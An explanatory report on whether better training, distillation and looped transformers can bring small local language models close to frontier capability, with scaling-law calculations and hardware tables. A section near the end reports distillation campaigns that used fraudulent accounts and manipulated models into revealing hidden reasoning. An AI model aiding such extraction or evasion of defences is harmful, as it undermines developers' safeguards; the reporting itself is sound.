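# Whether more efficient algorithms can bring small local AI models close to frontier capability

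## What a local machine can run, and what approaching the frontier could mean

A small local model is a language model that runs at usable speed on hardware one person owns, such as a phone, a laptop or a desktop computer with a good graphics card. In late 2026 that usually means up to about 40 billion parameters (the model's learned numbers) on a single card. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, and it runs in data centres. Small models have improved quickly enough that some people expect them to approach the frontier. The investor Tunguz, for instance, writes that Google's free Gemma 4 E4B runs entirely on a phone and matches GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model of May 2024. By Tunguz's count, the number of parameters needed to match GPT-4o's score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell 450-fold in 23 months.

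GPT-4o is no longer near the frontier, however. Whether the same methods can bring a laptop close to the best system of the day is a separate question. Answering it requires some background on how models work and what a laptop's hardware can do with them.

### Parameters, tokens and the scaling law

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Nearly all of today's models are transformers, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) describes as stacks of identical layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which draws in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes the result and typically holds most of the parameters, also called weights. The layers have the same structure, but each has its own parameters. Text enters at the bottom of the stack, and the top produces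 a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

Training starts from random weights. The training program gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. Loss measures how badly the model predicts. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so lower is better. A loss of 1.69 corresponds to a typical probability of about 18 percent for the correct token, which is better than it sounds because most sentences can continue in many ways.

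Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, worked out how loss depends on size and data. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The loss L of a model with N parameters, trained on D tokens, is the sum of a fixed floor E, a size penalty A/N^α and a data penalty B/D^β. The floor is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. The size penalty arises because even a perfectly trained transformer with N parameters falls short of that ideal, and the data penalty arises because training stops after a finite amount of text. The fitted values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

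Because the two penalties add, more data cannot remove the size penalty. With these constants, the size penalty is about 0.115 for a model of 27 billion parameters and 0.034 for one of a trillion, and no amount of text will shrink that difference of 0.08. But the exponents are small, so halving the size penalty takes nearly eight times as many parameters. The constants also describe only one way of building and training a transformer, and other ways might have different constants. Hoffmann and colleagues urged later work to raise the exponents, and the whole efficiency argument depends on that being possible.

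Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) spent on training, is approximately 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, each parameter uses about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the corrections are worked out. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer therefore has to choose between a larger model and more training text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute as the earlier Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a large range of tasks. This gives a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal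 only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. Developers who want a model that takes little compute to run train a small one on far more tokens per parameter.

The penalties of 0.115 and 0.034 above illustrate the shape of the relationship and are not measurements of today's models. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the formula's fit and found that the original optimiser had stopped too early and that rounding in the published constants substantially biases the predictions. Their fit did agree with the advice on balancing size and data, which Hoffmann and colleagues had also reached by two other methods. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula's forecasts and found that they got worse as the compute gap between the fitted and predicted runs grew.

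### Memory and speed

To run a model, a local machine must first hold its weights, which take up memory equal to the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. A model with 27 billion parameters stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each takes 54 GB. That does not fit on NVIDIA's most powerful consumer card, which the company's *GeForce RTX 5090* page lists with 32 GB of memory. The usual remedy is quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. At 4 bits, the same model takes 13.5 GB, plus some overhead. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* lists a 4-bit, 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 at 14 GB, compared with the 13 GB given by the formula alone.

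A conversation also takes memory, because the machine keeps a cache of intermediate results for every token so far. For Meta's Llama 3 8B, this cache takes about half a gigabyte at 4,000 tokens, by Patel and Singh's figures. At 128,000 tokens it would take 17.2 GB, more than the model's weights at 16 bits.

Fitting the model is not enough, because the machine must also read it quickly. To produce one token for one user, the processor fetches each weight in use from memory and performs about two operations with it. The arithmetic finishes long before the next weights arrive. Speed therefore has a ceiling:

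tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the memory can deliver each second, caps how fast these models can generate tokens, and a faster processor does not raise that cap. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition* entry lists a bandwidth of 1.79 TB per second, which limits a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits to about 133 tokens per second. Patel and Singh put the limit at 19 tokens per second for an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits on a flagship phone with a bandwidth of 77 GB per second.

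Real machines fall short of the ceiling. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on data-centre cards and found that the L4 achieved roughly 81 percent of its peak bandwidth and the much faster H100 only 27 percent. Most of the H100's time went on delays in launching each small step of the computation. *LazyWeights* (2026) adds a term for the bytes that a machine must fetch from storage when a model does not fit in memory, and that term soon matters far more than the ceiling. The 54 GB model on a 32 GB card would leave 22 GB to fetch for every token, which would take over three seconds at 7 GB per second, a plausible speed for a good solid-state drive.

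The speed formula counts the bytes read for each token, and a mixture-of-experts model reads only some of its weights, called the active parameters. It needs enough memory for all its parameters, but its speed depends on the active ones. Hardware Corner's *Apple M5 Max for Local LLMs* (2026) reports tests of such a model on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory. The model has 122 billion parameters, about 10 billion of them active, and takes up 69.6 GB at 4 bits. If the laptop had to read the whole file for each token, its memory bandwidth of 614 GB per second would limit it to fewer than 9 tokens per second. Reading only the active parameters raises that limit to more than 100.

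MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro and iPhone 18 Pro Max* (2026) lists 12 GB of memory for both phones, the same as their predecessors. According to Apple (2026), their A20 Pro chip has 50 percent more memory bandwidth than the A19 Pro, which MacRumors (2026) rates at 76.8 GB per second, so the A20 Pro's bandwidth should be about 115 GB per second. Apple (2026) lists desktops with up to 32 GB at 170 GB per second with the M6 chip, and up to 512 GB at 1.2 TB per second with the M5 Ultra. StorageReview reports up to 128 GB at 300 GB per second for laptops with NVIDIA's RTX Spark. The speed ceilings in the table are calculated with the formula and apply to dense models, which use every weight for every token.

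| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Ceiling for 27 billion parameters at 4 bits (tokens/s) | Ceiling for a dense model that fills the memory (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 18 Pro | 12 GB | about 115 | does not fit | 10 |
| Mac mini, M6 | up to 32 GB | 170 | 13 | 5 |
| Desktop with one RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1,790 | 133 | 56 |
| RTX Spark laptop | up to 128 GB | 300 | 22 | 2 |
| MacBook Pro, M5 Max | 128 GB | 614 | 45 | 5 |
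| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | up to 512 GB | 1,200 | 89 | 2 |

The last column shows why a large memory alone does not make a machine suitable for large models, unless they are mixtures of experts. The usable model sizes are also smaller than the memory suggests, because the operating system and other programs use some of it. Patel and Singh estimate that flagship phones can run models of roughly 4 billion parameters in 4-bit form.

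Developers of frontier models rarely disclose sizes, but Patel and Singh cite reports that the largest approach or exceed a trillion parameters. At 4 bits, a trillion parameters take 500 GB. That would barely fit in the largest Mac Studio's memory and is nearly sixteen times what an RTX 5090 holds. Consumer memory isn't growing fast enough to close that gap soon. 9to5Mac notes that before the M5 Ultra arrived, shortages had led Apple to cut the previous Mac Studio's memory options to just 96 GB. If local models are to come close to the frontier within a few years, most of the improvement will have to come from better methods.

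### The argument for local models

The optimistic argument usually appears in fragments. Put as strongly as possible, it has four premises:

1. Each new technique reduces what a given level of ability costs. Distillation trains a small student model on the outputs of a larger teacher. Looped transformers apply the same layers several times and so compute more without storing more. Quantization shrinks each weight, and longer reasoning spends more computation on each answer in place of a larger model.
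2. The techniques save on different things, so the savings multiply.
3. Developers publish their methods or competitors work them out, so the methods soon reach the people who build small models.
4. Researchers keep finding new techniques.

It follows that the hardware needed for any given level of ability keeps shrinking until it sits on a desk.

The argument is persuasive because the savings multiply. A trillion parameters take 2,000 GB at 16 bits and 500 GB at 4 bits. Suppose that better training lets a model with a quarter of the parameters perform as well, and that looping the layers saves another factor of four. The model then takes 31 GB and barely fits on the RTX 5090. The last two factors are invented for the example, but none of the three is far-fetched on its own.

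Some published estimates are much larger. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that the training compute needed to reach a given capability may fall about 60-fold in a year. The author expects a 20-fold reduction over the next year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. But cutting a model's training compute 20-fold does not necessarily make the model 20 times smaller, and a graphics card still has to hold the model.

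Premise 2 is the most doubtful, because two techniques may remove the same waste, so adding the second would save little. Premise 3 is more secure, though it proves less than its proponents may want. Epoch AI, a research group, distinguishes three ways in which developers with little compute become more efficient: inventing better methods than rivals with more compute, copying those rivals' methods, and training on the outputs of their models (distillation). Only invention offers a chance of overtaking the rivals, while the other two mainly help a developer catch up. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the efficiency gains in running models to distillation from ever-better frontier models. If so, much of the progress in small models depends on progress in large ones.

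### Three meanings of "approach"

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion is only about a *given* level of ability. People who say that local models are approaching the frontier may mean this or one of two other things.

Approaching the frontier could mean that local models reach the same scores as frontier models after a lag. Epoch AI claims, for example, that a single RTX 5090 can run models that match the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. Supporting this kind of claim requires dated scores for both groups on the same tests. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

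A much stronger claim is that the performance gap between the best local and the best frontier model at the same date is narrowing. A short lag does not establish this. Suppose the frontier gains 10 points a year on some index and local models trail by a year. The gap is 10 points. If the frontier speeds up to 20 points a year and the lag stays the same, the gap doubles, even though local models are now improving twice as fast. Hugging Face reports that the best model for a MacBook Pro went from 10 to 47 on a broad index of AI ability in 24 months. That is remarkable, but we can't tell whether the gap shrank without the frontier's scores at the same dates. The comparison also has to use tests on which the frontier model still has room to improve. Otherwise, the gap will close merely because the frontier model's score can't rise any further.

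There is a theoretical case that the gap will narrow. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a research brief, summarises a model by Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson in which the returns to additional compute shrink until even the fastest-growing developers gain little or no advantage. The scaling law behaves similarly: both penalties fall towards zero, so all sufficiently large, well-trained models converge on the same minimum loss. However, small differences in loss may not mean small differences in ability, and the brief limits its conclusion to prominent capability metrics.

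Finally, people may mean that local models are becoming good enough for most tasks. This could be true even while the gap to the frontier grows, because most tasks may not need the most capable model. Testing the claim requires evidence about what people ask of models and what counts as an acceptable answer. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues gathered such evidence in *Intelligence per Watt* (2025), using about a million single-turn queries, meaning one question and one answer. They found that local models could handle 88.7 percent of the queries if each went to whichever local model handled it best. The best single model, GPT-OSS-120B, averaged 71.4 percent across the four sets of queries, but it needs far more memory than one consumer graphics card has. Qwen3-4B, which is closer to what a phone can run, averaged 49.6 percent. On chat queries, a local answer counted as a success if an AI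 judge rated it at least equal to the answer from Qwen3-235B, an open model that was itself behind the best closed ones.

Single questions are also the easier part of what people now use AI for. In *Running local models is good now*, Boykis (2026) describes longer programming tasks on a 2022 Mac with 64 GB of memory. Boykis's personal impression was that the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 worked at about 75 percent of the accuracy and speed of frontier models. Boykis judges whether a model is good enough by how often its answers need checking against a model in the cloud.

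## Training small models on more data and from larger teachers

Training a small model on more text, better text, or the output of a larger model can improve it without increasing the memory it needs on the user's machine. Most developers of small models now combine all three methods.

### Training past the compute-optimal point

Researchers call it over-training when a developer gives a small model far more text than the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter recommends. The scaling law puts a price on it. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) has a size penalty of 0.0835 and a data penalty of 0.1632, so its loss lies 0.2467 above the floor. A model with 7 billion parameters has a size penalty of 0.1827. To match Chinchilla, it has to bring its data penalty down to the remaining 0.0640:

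410.7 / D^0.28 = 0.0640, which gives D ≈ 40 trillion tokens

That is 28 times as much text as Chinchilla was trained on. Because the smaller model has a tenth as many parameters, the training compute rises only 2.8-fold. The developer trains the model once, and it then uses about 126 billion fewer operations for every token it generates. After roughly 8.5 trillion generated tokens, these savings equal the extra training compute. At 4 bits per weight, the user needs 3.5 GB for the weights instead of 35 GB.

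Smaller models need still more text, and below a certain size no amount is enough. At about 2.9 billion parameters, the size penalty alone reaches 0.2467, so no smaller model can match Chinchilla. By the same constants, matching a stronger model, with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data, would take at least about 30 billion parameters.

These numbers are rough. The 0.0640 is the difference between two fitted quantities, so slightly different constants change the answer a lot. Besiroglu and colleagues give the unrounded constants from the 2022 paper's source files, along with their own re-estimate. The table shows the calculation repeated with each set.

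| Constants | Text a 7-billion model needs to match Chinchilla | Training compute relative to Chinchilla | Size below which no model can match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 40 trillion tokens | 2.8 times | 2.9 billion |
| Published, unrounded | 106 trillion tokens | 7.6 times | 3.9 billion |
| Re-estimated | no amount suffices | – | 10.7 billion |

The re-estimated constants fit the data best, and with them a 7-billion-parameter model never matches Chinchilla. These constants are also uncertain, since the standard error on A is about a quarter of its value.

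The formula is also least accurate when a small model is trained on this much data. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) did predict the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens, 32 times the usual ratio, from experiments that used much less compute. But the 7-billion model in the example would be at nearly 290 times the usual ratio. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the formula's errors reach several percent where size and data are most out of balance. An error of 3 percent on Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 is about 0.06, nearly the whole data penalty on which the example depends. Videau and colleagues remove most of this error by raising the sum of the two penalties to a fitted power. Under the corrected formula, model size still limits the loss, which settles at a level that depends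 on the number of parameters even with unlimited text.

A bigger reservation about the formula is that it describes one way of training on one kind of text, and developers keep changing both. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, trained on a dataset of 36 trillion tokens. The 4-billion-parameter version scores 50.6 on MMLU-Pro, a broad and difficult exam, while the previous generation's 7-billion-parameter model scores 45.0. It also leads on MATH, a set of competition problems, by 54.1 to 49.8. On the older MMLU exam, which depends more on recall, it trails by 73.0 to 74.2. In reasoning, one generation of better training more than made up for a 40 percent cut in size, though the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from more text and how much from better text.

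### Better text

Developers filter the text they collect, choose problems at a useful level of difficulty, and have larger models write new examples, known as synthetic data. Alibaba's team, for instance, removed problems that an existing model could answer without step-by-step reasoning.

A small, carefully selected training set can replace a much larger one, but mainly in larger models. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compared models fine-tuned on s1K, a set of 1,000 selected questions with written-out reasoning, with models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 examples. At 32 billion parameters, the s1K model scored 87.0 percent on the MATH benchmark, against 91.4 percent for DeepSeek's. At 1.5 billion parameters, the scores were 42.6 and 81.8 percent. Not all of that second gap is due to the training sets, because DeepSeek started its 1.5-billion-parameter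 model from a version already specialised in mathematics, according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate DeepSeek's work.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

In ordinary training, a model learns to predict the single token that came next in the text. If the text reads "She poured the tea into a mug", the model is trained to treat "mug" as right and everything else as wrong, although "cup" would have fit just as well. A larger, trained model might give "cup" a probability of 60 percent, "mug" 30 percent and "glass" 10 percent. In the classic form of distillation, the small model learns to reproduce all these probabilities, so it learns more from each token of text.

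Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, write the loss as

L_KD = −τ² Σ p_T(a) log p_S(a)

The sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary, and p_T and p_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to it. The temperature τ divides each model's raw scores before the software turns them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 shifts probability toward unlikely tokens, but Busbridge and colleagues got the best students at τ = 1. In the tea example, a student that gives 50, 30 and 20 percent has a loss of 0.938. The student reaches the minimum, 0.898, only by matching the teacher's probabilities exactly.

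Google used distillation to train Gemma 3. According to *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), the 12-billion-parameter version learned from a teacher model over 12 trillion tokens. That is 1,000 tokens per parameter, so Google combined distillation with heavy over-training.

Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, also worked out how much this saves. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens and fitted a formula that has this structure:

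L_S = L_T + g × (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ

L_S is the student's loss on real text, L_T is the teacher's, N_S is the student's size and D_S is the number of tokens it learns from. The constants are fitted separately to distillation runs. The factor g grows as the teacher gets stronger relative to what the student could have learned without a teacher. A better teacher therefore lowers the first term but raises the second, so strengthening the teacher helps the student up to a point and then makes it worse. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap. As the teacher improves, its predictions become harder for the student to imitate, until the student can no longer benefit from the teacher's improvements.

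The most important finding for local models is that distillation gets a small model to its limit sooner but does not change that limit, at least for loss on English web text, which is what these experiments measured. Given enough text or compute, ordinary training always catches up with distillation, even when the teacher is the best possible one. In the worked example, a good teacher might let a 7-billion-parameter model train on far fewer than 40 trillion tokens, but it would not let a 2-billion-parameter model match Chinchilla.

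The teacher also has to process every training token, which adds compute that counts against the saving. If an 8-billion-parameter student learns from a 70-billion-parameter teacher, running the teacher takes nearly three times as much compute as training the student. Developers can reduce the teacher compute per student by storing the teacher's probabilities and reusing them for several students.

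### Imitating written reasoning

The second form of distillation uses only the teacher's text. The developer gives the teacher a large set of problems, collects its worked solutions, discards the bad ones, and trains the student to predict the rest token by token. This works even if the developer can reach the teacher only through a paid service.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) contains the best-known demonstration of training small models on a larger model's output. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. It has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. DeepSeek used it to generate 800,000 examples, then fine-tuned six open models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on them. The smallest scored 28.9 percent on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), compared with 9.3 percent for GPT-4o. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of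 graduate-level science questions, it scored 33.8 percent, compared with 49.9 percent for GPT-4o.

*Qwen3 Technical Report* gives scores for both the distilled models and the standard versions of the same base models, which Meta and Alibaba tuned themselves. Comparing these scores helps show what the examples added.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, standard | Llama 8B, distilled from R1 | Qwen2.5 32B, standard | Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 |
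|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 6.3 | 50.4 | 18.8 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 54.8 | 89.1 | 84.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32.8 | 49.0 | 49.5 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 10.8 | 42.5 | 26.4 | 54.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 75.0 | 59.0 | 79.5 | 72.5 |
| BFCL (calling software tools) | 49.6 | 21.5 | 62.8 | 53.5 |

The gains in mathematics are very large, but the losses in the last two rows are substantial. The 8-billion model lost more than half its score in tool use, which matters a great deal for an assistant on a laptop. DeepSeek's examples taught one way of working and displaced some of what the standard tuning had taught. They also taught the models to write much longer answers, so part of the gain comes from extra inference compute. The title of *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning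 over Factual Recall* (2026) suggests a similar imbalance between skills and stored facts.

The teacher did matter, though. When DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model by reinforcement learning alone, rewarding correct answers for more than 10,000 steps, the model scored 47.0 percent on AIME 2024. It scored 72.6 percent when trained to imitate R1 instead.

### Letting the teacher grade the student's own work

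A student that only reads model solutions never practises recovering from its own mistakes. When it later takes a wrong step, it is in a situation that none of the solutions covered. On-policy distillation addresses this in a loop:

1. The student writes its own answer to a problem.
2. The teacher reads the answer and, at each position, works out which next tokens it considers likely, given what the student has written so far.
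3. Training makes the student more likely to choose tokens that the teacher rates higher than the student did, and less likely to choose the others.
4. The student writes new answers with its updated weights.

*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the teacher can thus respond to the student's mistakes with guidance that no fixed solution would contain. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the method as a form of reinforcement learning in which the teacher supplies the reward, instead of a checker that only marks the final answer right or wrong. The developer has to run the teacher on the student's text to get the teacher's probabilities, which usually means owning or downloading a larger model.

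Alibaba compared reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, starting each from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had already learned from a teacher's solutions and scored 55.0 percent on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 percent and took 17,920 GPU hours. On-policy distillation raised it from 55.0 to 74.4 percent and took 1,800 GPU hours, not counting the work of building the teacher.

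It is less clear whether distillation gives the student new abilities. Alibaba's team argues that it extends what the model can solve at all, because the share of AIME 2024 problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 90.0 to 93.3 percent. That is one more problem out of 30, and the gain on AIME 2025 was also one problem. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) tested several small students and found that, after distillation, their success rate in a single attempt never reached the rate they had achieved before with many attempts. It also stayed below the teacher's, and smaller students fell further short. The many-attempt rate mostly changed by 10 percentage points or less. The gains came from problems that the student could already solve some of the time. This makes distillation valuable for improving reliability, but less promising for giving small models new abilities.

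Newer variants of on-policy distillation produce considerably better students from the same teachers. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (November 2026) reports the strongest recent result. Its method, SD-OPD, beat plain on-policy distillation by 7.8 to 10.4 points on the average of six tests, including AIME and other mathematics competitions. It scored higher on every test in all five pairings of teacher and student, with students of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

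### Why the best teacher may not be the strongest

The capacity gap that Busbridge and colleagues found in loss also appears in reasoning. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that small students can learn more from a weaker teacher's short solutions than from a frontier model's elaborate ones, which may be too long or complex for them.

A more capable teacher can still be a worse one under on-policy distillation. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested four teachers on a 1.7-billion-parameter student. The most capable, a 4-billion-parameter model with extra reinforcement learning, was the least effective, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained the same way taught better. The paper's explanation is that the stronger teacher's token-by-token ratings did not separate the student's correct answers from its incorrect ones. A model that solves problems very well can still be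 poor at judging answers written in an unfamiliar style.

How closely a teacher's reasoning style matches the student's may matter more than how strong the teacher is. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared two 4-billion-parameter teachers with similar scores, and the one whose reasoning patterns were closer to the student's produced consistently better results. That teacher had also gone through reinforcement learning, which had produced the worst teacher in another paper. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that a student with 0.6 billion parameters got a far better training signal from a copy of itself that had seen a correct solution than from any larger model. For a 1.7-billion-parameter student, though, an 8-billion-parameter teacher gave the best signal on one of the two tests.

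All these students are tiny, and the problem may fade in models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, which a laptop can run. It is an obstacle for phones, because a better frontier model does not automatically produce a better phone model, and the developer may have to find or build a mid-sized teacher.

### Does the student only inherit?

The main objection to relying on distillation is that somebody has to build the teacher first. If so, distillation only transfers existing capability to smaller machines, and local models can improve as frontier models do but never match them.

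Busbridge and colleagues found that if a developer has to train a teacher for a single student, using the whole budget to train the student directly always gives a lower loss. Distillation is worthwhile when the teacher already exists or has other uses. The reasoning ability of DeepSeek's R1 came from reinforcement learning on a very large model. DeepSeek's early attempts to apply the same method directly to models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. Its best distilled model scored 72.6 percent on AIME 2024, while R1 scored 79.8 percent. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that further advances may still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

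But students sometimes outperform their teachers. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, an 8-billion-parameter student averaged 76.1 percent on the six tests, while its teacher, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, averaged 73.8 percent. The same student scored below the teacher when trained with plain on-policy distillation or with ExOPD, an earlier method from *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026). In *Dr. OPD* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter student had a higher average mathematics score than its 4-billion-parameter teacher. *Beyond the Teacher* (2026) found that small students can outperform larger teachers on agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions, even when the students start out much weaker.

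A teacher does not have to be better than its student to be useful. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports on one teacher that had trained on only 80 billion tokens and predicted all twelve sets of test text worse than its student did. The student still improved on seven of them.

So a student can surpass its teacher, and the simplest form of the objection fails. But these results support the optimistic argument less than they seem to. The 30-billion-parameter teacher is a mixture of experts that uses only 3 billion parameters per token, so the 8-billion-parameter student does more arithmetic per token than the teacher. Both models fit on a single consumer graphics card. Beating such a teacher by two points in mathematics is far short of beating the best model in a data centre.

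Checking outcomes helped the mathematics student pass its teacher and the agent students stay ahead of theirs. The method in *Dr. OPD* uses the correctness of the student's answers to decide which of the teacher's signals to follow, whereas plain imitation of the same teacher left a substantial gap. In *Beyond the Teacher*, ordinary on-policy distillation put the students ahead, but they lost much of their lead when it continued, because they were still being trained to match the teacher. Protecting the choices that had led to success helped them keep their lead. Outcome checks exist for mathematics and many agent tasks, but hardly for judgement or good prose. Frontier developers can also use these checks on much larger models.

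Reinforcement learning after distillation can close most of a small model's remaining gap with its teacher. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* lists a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 that rose from 55.5 to 69.8 percent on AIME 2024 in this way, and a 32-billion-parameter one that reached 79.7 percent, practically R1's own score with about a twentieth of the parameters. R1 was no longer changing by then, so these results are strong evidence that local models can match a *past* frontier model on a well-defined kind of task, but they give no reason to expect local models to gain on the current one.

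### Attempts to stop distillation

If small models depend on large teachers, their progress depends partly on whether the teachers' owners allow distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) calls distillation a legitimate method that frontier developers routinely apply to their own models. But it accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. DeepSeek trained its six distilled models on 800,000 examples, about a twentieth of that number of exchanges.

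Another defence is to withhold the most useful material. Training on written reasoning made R1's students good at mathematics, and OpenAI keeps its models' internal reasoning out of their final answers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reports that in 2026 the company stopped an organised effort, under way by early July, to extract this reasoning. The operators had manipulated the models into revealing it, without breaking into any database.

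Anthropic announced new defences in October. According to its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggests that they have cut the amount of data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. A 90 percent cut to the 16 million exchanges from February would leave 1.6 million, twice what DeepSeek used for its small models, while a 99 percent cut would leave 160,000. The s1K experiments suggest that even a few well-chosen examples can substantially improve a 32-billion-parameter model.

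Some ways of getting training data from frontier models are hard for any one company to block. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but that buying conversations from third parties remains hard to catch. Text from frontier models also ends up on the open web. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages used to train its base model contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, though it says it did not deliberately add such data in the final phase of that training.

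The companies have therefore turned to governments. In *What is AI distillation?*, Kobie (2026) reported in September that the United States had accused Chinese firms of aggressively copying its frontier models. China threatened countermeasures if Washington tried to constrain Chinese models. In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) urges Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which was still a proposal in November, and calls for sanctions on the companies involved. Existing law may offer little protection because, as Karim (2026) notes in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, a model's output may not be subject to copyright.

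These measures don't affect companies that distil their own models, as Google did with Gemma 3 and Alibaba did with the smaller Qwen3 models. They also don't affect teachers whose weights are public. DeepSeek released R1's weights, so anyone with enough hardware can read its full probabilities and use it for on-policy distillation, which customers of closed services usually can't do. If the restrictions hold, independent developers of small models will have to rely on open teachers such as R1. Any gap between the best open model and the frontier would then add to the gap between student and teacher.

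## Looped transformers, which use the same weights several times

Better training text and teacher models bring a small model closer to the limit set by its parameter count. Looping is meant to raise that limit by sending each token through the same layers several times. How much it helps depends on how much reusing layers improves the model compared with adding new ones.

### One token's path through the loop

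Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, use a typical design. Their model predicts the next token in four steps:

1. A few input layers process the text and produce a hidden state, a long list of numbers for each token.
2. The model mixes this first hidden state with the current one and runs the result through a shared block of layers.
3. It repeats step 2 until it has used the block R times.
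4. A few output layers turn the final hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

The mixing in step 2 keeps the original input available on every pass. When Schwethelm and colleagues left out the mixing, the model barely learned, and its loss was 7.40 instead of 2.79.

Suppose the shared block has 4 layers with 100 million parameters each. Looping it three times gives a depth of 12 layers. The table compares this with using the block once and with storing 12 separate layers, leaving aside the input and output layers.

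| | 4 layers, used once | 4 layers, looped three times | 12 separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored parameters | 400 million | 400 million | 1.2 billion |
| Memory for weights at 4 bits | 0.2 GB | 0.2 GB | 0.6 GB |
| Operations per token | 0.8 billion | 2.4 billion | 2.4 billion |
| Sets of cached attention results | 4 | 12 | 12 |

Looping reduces the memory needed to store the weights but saves little else. The model does the same amount of arithmetic as one with 12 separate layers. Its attention cache is usually the same size too, because a layer produces different results on each pass. It also takes about as long to run, because a 0.2 GB block does not fit in the on-chip cache of a typical consumer processor, so the processor has to fetch the block from memory again for every pass.

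The simplest stopping rule is to fix R in advance. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Ouro, a family of looped models that use a learned exit gate instead. After each pass, the gate computes the probability of stopping at that point. If it gives 20, 50 and 60 percent after the first three passes, the cumulative probability of having stopped is 20 percent after the first, 60 percent after the second (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) and 84 percent after the third (1 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4). The model stops as soon as this total reaches a chosen threshold, so a threshold of 50 percent gives two passes and one of 80 percent gives three.

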